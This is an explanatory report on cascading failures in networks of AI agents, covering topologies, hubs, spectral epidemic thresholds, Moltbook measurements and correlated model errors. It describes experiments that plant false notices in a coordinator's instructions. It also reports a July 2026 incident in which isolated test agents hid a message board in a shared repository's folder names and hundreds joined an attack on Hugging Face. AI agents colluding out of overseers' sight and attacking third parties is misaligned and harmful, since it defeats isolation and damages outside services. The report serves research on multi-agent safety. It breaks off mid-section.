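# Cascading failures in networks of AI agents: how network structure, hubs and capacity caps affect cascade size and recovery time

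## What a cascade in a network of AI agents is

In a cascading failure, one part of a connected system breaks and causes other parts to break, which then cause more to break. Cascading failures happen in power grids, banking systems and computer networks. They can also happen among AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little step-by-step human direction, when those agents exchange messages, share work or rely on the same services.

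Suppose a team of 26 agents, one coordinator and 25 workers, has to rebuild a company's sales reports. The coordinator reads an out-of-date notice and tells every worker that the sales data is now on a different server. Each worker then writes its part of the code for the wrong server. The workers made no errors of their own, but all 25 parts contain the same error, so the coordinator finds no disagreement when it compares them.

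Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested a similar case. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data migration in the first agent's system-level instructions, then tracked its spread in six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. In the frameworks with a coordinator, the coordinator sent the notice to all the workers once it had accepted it. In LangGraph, one of these frameworks, a high share of agents already had it by the second message step. In five of the six frameworks, the notice eventually reached every agent, even in some teams with a reviewer. Language models learn to follow system-level instructions, so the experiment measures how far an error spreads after an agent has accepted it, not how often such errors start.

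### Agents, links and failures

In an agent network, each agent is a node, and a directed link connects two agents wherever one's output, work or availability can affect the other. Xie and colleagues draw a link from agent j to agent i when j's output becomes part of the text i uses to produce its next output, so the arrow follows the influence. Software engineers often draw dependency arrows the other way, from the program that needs something to the program that supplies it. A coordinator that hands out tasks and a worker that reports back have links in both directions.

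An agent's degree is the number of links it has. A hub is an agent or service with far more links, or far more traffic, than most others in its network. Incoming and outgoing links sometimes need separate counts. For example, a monitoring agent that reads every message and sends none has a very high incoming degree but cannot pass an error to anyone.

A study of cascades also has to define failure. This is easy for a crashed agent but harder for a false claim, because an agent may repeat the claim only to reject it. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. They don't count explicit rejections.

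The seed is the agent or agents whose failure starts a cascade, and the cascade size is the number or share of agents that fail after it. In the sales example, the seed is the coordinator and the whole team fails. If one worker had misread the notice instead, the damage might have stopped with that worker. Xie and colleagues compared these two kinds of seed in LangGraph and CrewAI, using a coordinator in both frameworks. A claim planted in the coordinator reached 100% of the agents in both, while a claim planted in a worker reached an average of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. An average of 9.7% could come from many runs in which almost nothing happened and a few in which the coordinator accepted the worker's claim and every agent failed. The probability of very large cascades, the tail of the size distribution, therefore needs separate treatment from the average.

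Recovery time runs from the first failure until the network again works at a stated level, for example with 95% of agents giving correct output. A recovery time means little without that level. A sensible test of recovery would also require the network to stay there. Restarting 25 workers may take a minute, but they will fail again if the wrong server address is still in their shared files. Xie and colleagues similarly count a "false consensus" only when the share of agents holding the claim stays above a threshold for a set number of rounds.

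### Seven patterns of links

Topology is the pattern of links in a network. Three measurements describe most of what matters about it, and Albert and Barabási organise their review, *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, around them. Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs. The clustering coefficient is the share of possible links between an agent's neighbours that actually exist. If an agent has k neighbours with E links among them, its clustering coefficient is 2E/(k(k−1)). For example, four neighbours form six possible pairs, so if three of those pairs are linked, the agent has a clustering coefficient of 0.5. The spread of degrees is how much the number of links varies from agent to agent.

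Four topologies are built without randomness. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and a ring is a chain whose last agent links back to the first. In a star, such as the sales team, one central agent links to all the others, which have no links among themselves. In a complete graph, every agent links to every other, roughly as when a whole team talks in one shared chat.

The other three come from random procedures. An Erdős–Rényi random graph links every possible pair of agents with the same probability p. With 1,000 agents and p = 0.01, this produces about 5,000 links and an average degree of about ten, and most agents' degrees are close to that average. *Using graph concepts to understand the organization of complex systems* gives formulas for clustering and path length. Clustering is the average degree divided by the number of agents, here 0.01, and path length is about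 ln(1,000)/ln(10), which is 3.

A Watts–Strogatz small-world network starts as a ring in which each agent is linked to its nearest neighbours, for example the ten closest. The ring has many triangles, with a clustering coefficient of 0.67, but its paths are long, averaging about 50 steps between agents in a network of 1,000. The procedure then moves one end of each link, with a small probability, to a random agent. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) describes how path length falls as this probability rises. It falls because agents near the ends of a few long shortcuts can use them too. With a tenth of the links moved, the average path drops to between four and five steps, while clustering is still about 0.49.

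A Barabási–Albert scale-free network starts with a few agents that are all linked to each other, then adds new agents one at a time. Each new agent makes m links to existing agents and is more likely to pick those that already have many links, which is called preferential attachment. According to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), the resulting network has an average degree of 2m and low clustering, of order 1/N for N agents, and the number of agents with degree k falls off as k⁻³. This decline is slower than in a random graph, so hubs can form. With m = 5 and 1,000 agents, more than half the agents have five to seven links and the biggest hub has around 150.

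The table puts the seven side by side for 1,000 agents, with about ten links per agent in the three random models.

| Topology | Average steps between two agents | Clustering | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 334 | 0 | 2, or 1 at the ends |
| Ring | 250 | 0 | 2 |
| Star | 2 | 0 | 999 in the middle, 1 elsewhere |
| Complete graph | 1 | 1 | 999 |
| Erdős–Rényi | about 3 | 0.01 | mostly 4 to 16 |
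| Watts–Strogatz, a tenth of links moved | 4 to 5 | about 0.49 | mostly 8 to 12 |
| Barabási–Albert | about 3 | below 0.05 | mostly 5 to 7, biggest hub around 150 |

People often use "small world" for any network with short routes, and Albert and Barabási point out that random graphs are small worlds in that sense. A Watts–Strogatz small world has many triangles as well as short routes.

Real networks can also combine high clustering with hubs, which the models produce separately. Albert and Barabási report that the Internet of the late 1990s, with each administrative domain as a node, had a clustering coefficient between 0.18 and 0.3, against about 0.001 for a comparable random graph. It also had hubs, and its degrees followed a power law. The Watts–Strogatz model lacks hubs and the Barabási–Albert model has hardly any clustering, so a result for either may not carry over to a network of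 agents that has both.

### Four ways for a failure to pass

A network's topology determines which agents can affect which others. Whether one agent's failure brings down another depends on the failure rule, and four rules cover most cases in cascade research.

- Under single contact, one failed neighbour is enough to make an agent fail, with some probability at each contact. False claims can spread this way, and so can malicious instructions that agents copy into their own messages.
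- Under the rule of several failing neighbours, an agent fails only when enough of its neighbours have failed, for example half of them. An agent that takes a majority vote over its colleagues' answers behaves like this.
- Under overload, the work of a failed agent moves to others, and some of these fail because they now have more than they can handle. The load an agent can bear before it fails is its holding capacity.
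- Under lost support, an agent stops because something it needs has stopped, such as a database or another agent's result. No false message and no extra work has to reach it.

We can't say whether a topology is fragile without specifying the failure rule. For example, we can compare a ring of 26 agents with a complete graph of 26 when one agent fails in each.

Suppose first that failure passes by single contact and each contact has a one in ten chance of passing it on. In the first round, the seed brings down on average 2.5 of its 25 neighbours in the complete graph and 0.2 of its two neighbours in the ring, so the complete graph looks far more dangerous under this rule. Now suppose that an agent fails only when at least half its neighbours have failed. In the complete graph, each remaining agent has one failed neighbour out of 25, so no other agent fails. In the ring, each neighbour of the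 seed has one failed neighbour out of two, which is half, so it fails too. The failure spreads this way in both directions, and the entire ring is down after 13 rounds.

The complete graph also handles overload better than the ring, because the seed's work splits 25 ways and adds only 4% to each agent's load. In the ring, the seed's two neighbours would each get 50% more. When failures spread through lost support, the outcome depends on how many neighbours an agent needs. If it needs all of them, one failure stops the whole complete graph at once and the whole ring more slowly. If it needs only one, neither network loses another agent.

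Several agents can also fail together without a cascade. If all 25 workers run on the same language model and that model misreads a date format, they all fail at the same time, even though none of them passed an error to another. This is called a common-cause failure. Cutting links between the workers would not prevent it, so counting it as a cascade overstates how dangerous the links are.

### Why the question has come up for AI agents

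Most of this theory is older than language models. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the case for applying it to AI agents in the section on network effects in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They expect three changes as AI agents take over network positions that people used to hold. Networks may get larger because software is easy to copy, interactions may get faster, and links may get denser because a general-purpose agent can deal with many more kinds of partner than a specialised program can. They base these expectations on the properties of software, not on measurements of working agent networks, and they describe groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare.

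They do report one small experiment on how errors build up. They took 100 news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and then had GPT-3.5 rewrite each article repeatedly in different styles. GPT-3.5 answered about 96% of the questions correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the rate of loss was constant, each rewrite lost about 6% of the answers that were still correct. Both models are now old, and no rewriter could check the original article, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. The experiment also followed a single chain of rewrites, with no hub that could have sent one bad version to many readers at once.

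Hammond and colleagues also worry about how links form between agents. Agents may come to prefer partners that answer faster or cost less, which could concentrate links on a few agents through the same preferential attachment that produces hubs in the Barabási–Albert model. An agent could then become more central than anyone intended. Many agents also run on a small number of underlying models, which is a second source of concentration. But the most connected or busiest part of a network need not be the one that causes it to collapse. Hammond and colleagues note that in power grids, the lines most likely to trigger a collapse are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded.

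In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for research worth up to $10 million. The funders are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British public research agency. The multi-agent risks report was one of three papers that inspired the call. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expect to name the recipients in autumn.

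Schmidt Sciences' call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* covers cascades only briefly. The full text uses the phrase "cascading failures" twice, first among the weaknesses that new tests of agent networks should look for and then among the risks that belong to whole populations of agents. It mentions "interaction topology" once, in a list of things that might help predict how a population behaves. It does not mention hubs, small-world networks or scale-free networks. Its closest equivalent to a cap on a hub is a brief mention of circuit breakers and "limits on agent action rates" as ways to stabilise volatile networks.

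Two of the call's exclusions affect anyone who wants to apply results from network science. Schmidt Sciences will not fund work on toy systems that never engages with frontier-model agents in realistic conditions, and all seven topologies above are toy systems until someone tests them with such agents. It also excludes solutions that need one privileged party in charge of every agent. This rules out the easiest setting for a cap, a team whose single owner can change any link or limit, even though the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes most current deployments as such teams.

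## Hubs in agent networks and shared causes of failure

Limiting a hub requires knowing which agent it is. An agent can be a hub because it has many links, because it handles a lot of traffic, or because many of the shortest paths between other agents run through it. The usual measure of this last property is betweenness. To calculate an agent's betweenness, we take each pair of other agents, find the share of their shortest paths that runs through it, and add up the shares for all pairs.

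These measures can pick out three different agents even in a small network. Suppose ten agents work in two teams. The first team has a supervisor, A, and five workers arranged in a ring. Each worker is linked to A and to its two neighbors in the ring. The second team has three agents, all linked to each other, and one of them, C, looks things up in a database for the other two. The tenth agent, B, carries material between the teams. It is linked to two workers that aren't neighbors and to C's two teammates. C exchanges 500 messages an hour with each teammate, and every other link carries 20.

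| Agent | Links | Messages an hour | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the supervisor | 5 | 100 | 2.3 |
| B, the go-between | 4 | 80 | 18.3 |
| C, the database agent | 2 | 1,000 | 0 |

Agent A has the most links, but if it stops working, the shortest paths between other agents get no longer, because each one through A has an equally short alternative. If agent B stops, the two teams lose contact. Agent C is on no shortest path between other agents, but it handles ten times as many messages as A, so it is the most likely to reach its holding capacity. Which hub matters most therefore depends on the failure rule. If A accepts a false claim, it can pass the claim to five agents in one step, but only B can pass it to the other team.

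### How hubs arise

Many hubs are designed into the network. A supervisor is linked to every worker, and a shared database or memory store is linked to every agent that reads it. Hubs reduce the number of links needed. A team of 26 agents needs 25 links if everything goes through one coordinator, compared with 325 if every agent talks to every other.

Other hubs grow, for example through preferential attachment, in which newcomers link to whatever is already popular. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that opened on 28 January 2026, where AI agents post, comment and upvote and humans are only supposed to watch. They sorted the accounts that posted in the first twelve days into four equal groups by date of first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per account and the latest 1.9. The medians were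 21 and 1, so a few very popular accounts can't explain the whole gap.

This fits preferential attachment, but Price and colleagues don't claim it was the cause. Late accounts had fewer days to collect votes. Early accounts may also have had more skilled operators or promotion from the platform. Upvotes aren't links, although they could affect links if agents mostly read the posts with the most votes.

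### What researchers have measured on Moltbook

Most of what we know about the structure of large agent networks comes from one forum, Moltbook. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) reconstructs the forum's reply network from data collected on 2 February, five days after launch. The network had 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed links. The top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and agents with many links mostly interacted with agents that had few.

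Hou and Ji draw each link from the commenter to the agent it replies to, and Price and colleagues do much the same. Influence mostly runs the other way, because the commenter is responding to what the other agent wrote. An agent that receives many comments could therefore spread its errors to many others, while an agent that writes many comments is exposed to many others' errors. In Price and colleagues' data, the most prolific commenter wrote to 3,473 other accounts, but no account received comments from more than 423. When they scored accounts separately for giving and receiving attention, no account was in the top twenty for both. Only about 1% of links were reciprocated.

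The figure of 423 is probably too low, because Moltbook's public interface returned at most 100 comments per post. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset covering 30 days and 11,874 agents, records 895 different commenters on a single post by the same account.

*MoltGraph* also shows that link counts and betweenness can differ widely on a real platform. In its network, which links agents that engaged with the same post or comment at nearly the same time, the top 1% of agents had 12% of the links but 46% of the betweenness. Price and colleagues linked agents that post in the same communities and found that only four of the top ten agents by links were also in the top ten by betweenness. Choosing hubs by link count alone would therefore have missed six of the ten agents that do most to connect the rest.

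Researchers disagree about how clustered agent networks are. *MoltGraph* reports average clustering of 0.61 for its agent network, and Hou and Ji report more clustering than in nearly all the human networks they used for comparison. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes clustering as low, with an average path of 3.44 steps, but its average degree and density imply a sample of only about 380 agents. Clustering also depends on how links are defined. If we link all agents that engage with the same post, five commenters produce ten links and ten triangles even if none of them read each other's comments.

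Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison with human networks in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*. They counted how many group interactions each participant joined. On Moltbook, a group is the author of a post and everyone who commented on it within the same hour. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal these counts were. It is 0 if everyone joined the same number of groups and close to 1 if a few participants account for nearly all the activity. The averages in the table are calculated from their counts of groups, group sizes and participants.

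| Network | Groups per participant | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 20.6 | 0.863 |
| Enron company email | 7.3 | 0.727 |
| Face-to-face contact at a conference | 41.9 | 0.371 |
| Physics co-authors | 3.0 | 0.285 |
| Two Reddit forums | 1.4 | 0.205 |
| Stack Overflow | 1.1 | 0.100 |

Moltbook is the most unequal of the six, but the table exaggerates the difference between it and the human forums. If everyone in the Stack Overflow sample joined at least one thread and the average was 1.1, the Gini coefficient could not exceed about 0.11. For Reddit, the limit is about 0.27. These samples have too few threads per person to show large inequality even if it existed. Enron's email is a better comparison, and it is nearly as unequal as Moltbook.

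Lu and colleagues also flagged 66% of Moltbook's active accounts as likely puppets, for example because they posted several times within seconds or repeated near-identical text. Without these accounts, inequality is high, with a Gini coefficient of 0.781 in their main results and 0.855 in their methods section, which starts from a different figure. The hubs could come from how AI agents behave or from how Moltbook's feed ranks posts. Lu and colleagues couldn't easily distinguish these causes because they had no comparable logs from a second agent platform. Their controlled tests with language models don't resolve the question either, because the researchers chose the topology themselves.

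A comment also doesn't show that an agent believed what it read. These networks show which agents a false claim could reach, but not what share of agents would adopt it.

### Very unequal or scale-free?

The data don't support calling Moltbook scale-free, so results proved for scale-free networks may not apply to it. *MoltGraph* fitted power laws to three versions of the network and got exponents between 1.95 and 2.83, but the goodness-of-fit values were between 0.00 and 0.02, so a true power law would rarely produce data like these. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports an exponent of about 1.70 for activity per agent. A power law with an exponent below 2 has an infinite average, so on any real platform the tail must eventually fall faster than such a power law predicts.

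Whether real networks are scale-free is also disputed outside research on agents. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, argued that few real networks are scale-free in the strict sense. Others objected that the test was too strict. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) describes a reply by Voitalov and colleagues, who allowed the low-degree part of the distribution to depart from a power law and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare. Many networks also passed the paper's own test, which takes random samples of nodes and checks whether the degree distribution changes with network size as a power law would predict.

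*Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) builds on a result by Stumpf, Wiuf and May that part of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free. Every Moltbook dataset covers only part of the platform, so the whole platform could still be scale-free even if a dataset fails a test for scale-free structure.

Many questions about cascades can be answered without settling whether the number of links per agent follows a power law. Suppose 990 agents have 5 links each and 10 agents have 200 each, which is nothing like a power law. The ten hubs are 1% of the agents but hold 29% of all link ends, so a random link leads to a hub 29% of the time. The average agent has about 7 links, while the average agent at the end of a random link has about 61. This inequality alone means that a failure passing along links will tend to reach a hub early, and from there it can spread to many other agents.

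Extrapolating to larger networks is less safe. In a power law with exponent α, the largest degree grows roughly as N^(1/(α−1)), where N is the number of agents. If a network becomes a hundred times larger, its biggest hub grows about 13-fold with an exponent of 2.8 and 100-fold with an exponent of 2. *MoltGraph*'s fits span both values. A log-normal distribution, which can look similar over the measured range, would eventually give slower growth. Results that depend on the limit of an infinitely large scale-free network have equally weak support. It seems better to measure the actual hubs, and to measure them again when the network grows.

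### Failing together without a cascade

A common-cause failure can look like a cascade in the records. Suppose 1,000 agents run on one model, and on 2% of days they all receive a document that this model misreads. On those days all 1,000 fail, and on other days none do. A chart of failures per day would look like that of a network with rare cascades that reach every agent, even if the agents had no links to one another.

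Running the agents on different models does not fully protect against shared failures, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that, when several got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

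*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme pair, one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated relationship. On one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The paper also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing weak models with better ones may make shared failures rarer without making the remaining errors more independent.

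Some agreement between models happens by chance. Two models that each pick at random among three wrong options will match a third of the time. Models also tend to pick answers in certain positions, which raises the chance level. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) corrected for this by shuffling each model's own wrong answers. On 46 graduate-level science questions, it found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models appeared to share some errors, and that the models were confident in these answers. The sample is small, and one comparison, based on only 12 questions, isn't statistically significant.

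Agreement among joint errors also doesn't measure how often joint errors happen. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of answer pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one model is wrong. For example, suppose two models give the same wrong answer on 10 questions and different wrong answers on 5, and only one of them is wrong on another 15. They agree on 67% of their joint errors, but their score is 10/30, or 0.33. This score is more useful than the agreement rate for deciding whether a second model would catch the first one's errors.

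The models in these tests answered separately, so their agreement can't have come from messages between them. In a working network, agents share models and also exchange messages, so their agreement could come from either, and we need other evidence to tell which.

Timing is often the easiest evidence to get for telling a shared cause from a cascade. A shared cause can hit every agent at once, however far apart they are in the network, while a cascade starting from one failed seed needs 13 rounds to reach every agent in the ring of 26. Timing is weaker evidence in a star or a complete graph, where a cascade can reach every agent in one or two steps.

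The order of failures also helps distinguish spread between agents from a shared cause. If failure passes by single contact, every agent that fails after the seed should have a neighbour that failed before it, and agents with no path from the seed should keep working. If isolated agents fail at the same rate as connected ones, a shared cause is more likely. But this evidence can mislead, because linked agents often share a model, an owner or a type of task, and may fail one after another without one failure causing the next. Shalizi and Thomas described the same problem for human social networks in 2011.

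Message traces are stronger evidence because they show whether an agent had read the error before making it. They work best for unusual errors. If a wrong server address appears in only one notice, the agent almost certainly got it from that notice, whereas a popular misconception could also have come from the model itself. The best test is to remove the message and run the agent again on the same task. This takes several runs because language models don't always give the same answer. If the agent fails just as often without the message, the message made no difference.

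### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The agents installed software through a shared package repository, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Some agents found that they could leave each other messages in its folder names. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

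The repository connected these nominally unlinked agents, putting them all within two steps of one another, as in a star network. It was a hub both by its number of links and by the number of shortest paths that ran through it. Heavy use by agents had already caused an outage on 4 July, before OpenAI switched to a fresh copy. One agent then became a second hub. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with it.

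There is good evidence that participation in the attack spread between agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent's result appeared there. The agents' behaviour also had shared causes, since about 95% of those involved ran on the same model and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents had also set up a different message board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it, so the tendency to build such boards evidently didn't have to pass from agent to agent.

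METR could distinguish independent invention from copying for one small habit, the use of personal mailboxes. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July. About five hours later another agent created its own, and METR believes it invented the idea independently. In its reasoning, the second agent treated the mailbox as a new convention it might introduce. Later, an agent inspected an existing mailbox and explicitly copied the pattern.

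In another case, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously around 01:30 on 12 July, including agents from two batches with different start times. From this timing, METR concluded that an outside process had probably killed them.

We can't tell from the report how much of the attack as a whole was due to spread and how much to the shared model and tasks. METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and it relied heavily on AI agents, some of which made errors, to analyse the transcripts. More importantly, its main dataset contains only agents that interacted with the board. To measure the board's effect, we would need to know what agents with the same model and impossible tasks did if they never found it.

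## Failures that pass with a single message

When one failing neighbour is enough to make an agent fail, two probabilities and one property of the network largely determine whether an error grows or dies out. Suppose every agent in a team reads its neighbours' latest messages in each round of work, and some agents hold a false claim, such as a wrong server address. Each message from an agent that holds the claim has a probability β of making its reader adopt it. Each agent that holds the claim has a probability δ of dropping it each round, for example because it checks the address.

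Xie and colleagues write this as an equation for each agent. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. A neighbour j can pass the claim on only if it holds it, so its attempt fails with probability 1 − βsⱼ(t). If the attempts are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of these terms. Agent i's probability in the next round is then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

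The first part covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that didn't hold it and adopted it from at least one neighbour.

Early in an outbreak almost no agent holds the claim, which allows two simplifications. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1. And the probability that at least one of several unlikely attempts succeeds is close to the sum of their probabilities. For example, two attempts at 5% each succeed with probability 9.75%, which is nearly 10%. This leaves a linear equation, in which the sum runs over i's neighbours:

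sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β∑ⱼsⱼ(t)

If we apply this equation round after round, the outbreak settles into a fixed pattern across the agents, and the whole pattern grows or shrinks by the same factor each round. In this pattern, adding up the values of an agent's neighbours gives the agent's own value times some number, and that number is the same for every agent. The number is the spectral radius ρ(A), where A is the matrix of links, and the pattern is the principal eigenvector. The growth factor is therefore 1 − δ + βρ(A), and the claim grows when

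βρ(A) > δ

The claim grows when β/δ is above 1/ρ(A). Epidemiologists often write the condition this way, as *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) does, and call 1/ρ(A) the epidemic threshold.

### A worked example

We can compare three networks of 26 agents, all with β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3. In a ring, we can give every agent the value 1. The values of its two neighbours add up to 2, so ρ(A) = 2. In a complete graph, each agent has 25 neighbours, so the same values add up to 25 and ρ(A) = 25. In a star with 25 workers, we can give the coordinator the value 5 and each worker the value 1. Each worker's only neighbour is the coordinator, whose value is five times the worker's. The workers' values add up to 25, which is five times the coordinator's, so ρ(A) = 5.

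| Network | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Growth factor per round | β needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | above 0.15 |
| Star | 5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | above 0.06 |
| Complete graph | 25 | 1.25 | 1.95 | above 0.012 |

The claim dies out in the ring and, more slowly, in the star. In the complete graph it nearly doubles each round. The star has one link fewer than the ring, yet it is much closer to the boundary between dying out and spreading, because all its links meet at one agent.

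The doubling can't continue, because after five rounds the linear equation gives 28 agents holding the claim, and the network has only 26. In the full equation, growth stops at about 17 agents, when as many agents drop the claim each round as adopt it.

### What the condition guarantees

Both simplifications overestimate the spread, so the condition is more reliable for showing that an outbreak will die out than for predicting that it will persist. *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi, 2016) notes that the linear equation gives an upper bound on the exact probabilities in a continuous-time version of this model. If β/δ is below 1/ρ(A), the outbreak dies out quickly. Above that value it may still die out, and in a star the true threshold is higher than 1/ρ(A).

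Chance also affects whether a claim spreads, which the equation leaves out because it follows averages. In the complete graph above, about one seed in eight fails to start a wide spread, for example because it drops the claim before anyone adopts it. This estimate treats each adopter's later spread as independent.

The model also lets a corrected agent adopt the claim again. If corrections are permanent, an outbreak may stay small even when the growth condition holds. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that this happens on a ring, where the claim can only move left or right until it stops. For example, with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, the condition holds on a ring, since 0.4 is greater than 0.3. But each agent has only a 45% chance of passing the claim to the next one before dropping it, so on a long ring the average outbreak reaches fewer than three agents, including the seed.

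One-way links cause the opposite problem. If the coordinator sends messages to the workers but never reads their replies, no claim can travel in a loop, so the spectral radius ρ(A) is zero. The condition then rules out growth for any β, yet a claim in the coordinator can still reach workers directly. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, about four of the 25 workers would adopt it on average. If the coordinator never drops the claim, every worker eventually adopts it. Planting a false notice in a coordinator's permanent instructions has nearly this effect, and the fitted correction probabilities in Xie and colleagues' experiments were close to zero. For one-way pipelines, it's better to follow the claim along the links than to rely on the spectral radius.

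Finally, using a single β and δ means treating all agents as equally likely to accept an error and equally good at correcting themselves. That assumption doesn't fit a team with one careful reviewer, although the same method works if each link has its own β.

### Why a seed at the hub does more damage

In the star, an error is most dangerous when it starts at the coordinator. The coordinator's value in the pattern that gives the star its spectral radius is five times a worker's, so a claim that starts at the coordinator contributes five times as much to that pattern as one that starts at a worker.

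The linear equation gives the expected number of agents holding the claim after each round. If the coordinator is the seed, this number rises from 1 to 1.95, then 2.30 and 2.39, before it starts to fall. If a worker is the seed, it falls from the start, to 0.75, 0.62 and 0.55. Both outbreaks eventually die out, as the condition predicts. However, an error at a hub can still do some damage in a network below the threshold. In a ring or a complete graph, all agents have the same value, so the position of the seed makes no difference.

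Xie and colleagues use this eigenvector argument to explain why, in their tests, claims planted in the coordinator spread much further than claims planted in a worker. The argument predicts the direction of this gap correctly, but the size of the gap is a poor test of it, because the eigenvector describes small outbreaks and the claims planted in the coordinator reached every agent. Any model in which workers receive messages only from the coordinator would also predict a large gap.

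Networks with one-way links have two such patterns. One ranks agents by how much they receive and the other by how much they spread, and the two rankings match only when all links run in both directions. We need the spreading pattern to find the most dangerous seed, and agents that only read score zero in it.

### Why the threshold vanishes in large scale-free networks

A hub with k links forms a star with its neighbours, so the network's spectral radius, ρ(A), is at least √k regardless of the other links. In the Barabási–Albert network of 1,000 agents, the biggest hub has about 150 links, so ρ(A) is at least 12. The biggest hub's link count grows with the square root of the number of agents. With ten million agents, it would be around 15,000, and ρ(A) would be at least 122. As the network grows, 1/ρ(A) tends to zero, so even a very unpersuasive claim meets the growth condition in a large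 enough network.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, found the vanishing threshold by another route. They grouped nodes by degree. A node with k links has k chances to catch an infection, so well-connected nodes are infected more often. A random link is also more likely to lead to a well-connected node. Combining these two effects near the boundary, we find that an infection persists when

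(β/δ) × ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ > 1

where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ the average of the squared degrees. The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is simply the average degree of the node at the end of a random link. In the earlier example with ten large hubs, it was about 61, against 7 for the average agent. With δ = 0.3, a claim could persist there if β were above 0.005. If all agents had 7 links, β would have to be above 0.043. In a power law with an exponent of 3 or less, the ratio grows without limit as the network grows.

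Simulations on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes gave the same result. However, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that weak infections persist at extremely low levels. In a Barabási–Albert network where each new node brings m links, the infected share is about 2exp(−1/(mλ)), with λ = β/δ. For m = 5 and λ = 0.02, this is less than one node in 10,000. They suggested that this explains why computer viruses of the late 1990s survived for months after antivirus software was available but infected only a tiny share of computers. In a network of 1,000 agents, a share that low is less than one agent, so the claim has died out.

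Their method ignores which particular nodes are linked, and it wrongly predicts a positive threshold for exponents well above 3 when recovered nodes can be infected again. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, proved that the threshold in this case is also zero for every exponent above 3. A large hub infects many of its neighbours, and they can reinfect it after it recovers, so together they can keep an infection going for a very long time. If recovery makes nodes permanently immune, this can't happen, and the threshold is positive for exponents above 3.

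Bhamidi, Nam and colleagues (2019), in *Survival and extinction of epidemics on random graphs with general degrees*, found exactly which random graphs allow a weak infection to die out quickly when nodes can be reinfected. The probability that a node has k links must fall at least exponentially with k, as it does in an Erdős–Rényi graph. If nodes with very many links are more common than that, an infection that starts at every node persists at any infection rate.

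A corrected agent that loses its context and rereads the hub's old message can adopt the claim again, while an agent that stores the correction permanently is closer to being immune. For exponents between 2 and 3, the threshold vanishes in both cases. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* shows that, with reinfection, this holds whether hubs link mostly to each other or mostly to nodes with few links. This removes one objection to applying the result to Moltbook, where agents with many links mostly interact with agents that have few.

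A bigger objection is that these results are about infinitely large networks. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) points out that any finite network has a positive threshold, at or above 1/ρ(A). We can calculate ρ(A) directly if we know the links.

### Why a few shortcuts speed the spread

Small-world networks have no large hubs, and shortcuts barely change their spectral radius, ρ(A). In a ring where each agent is linked to its ten nearest neighbours, ρ(A) is 10, and it stays close to 10 after a tenth of the links are moved to random agents. The two networks therefore look equally dangerous when judged by the growth condition alone.

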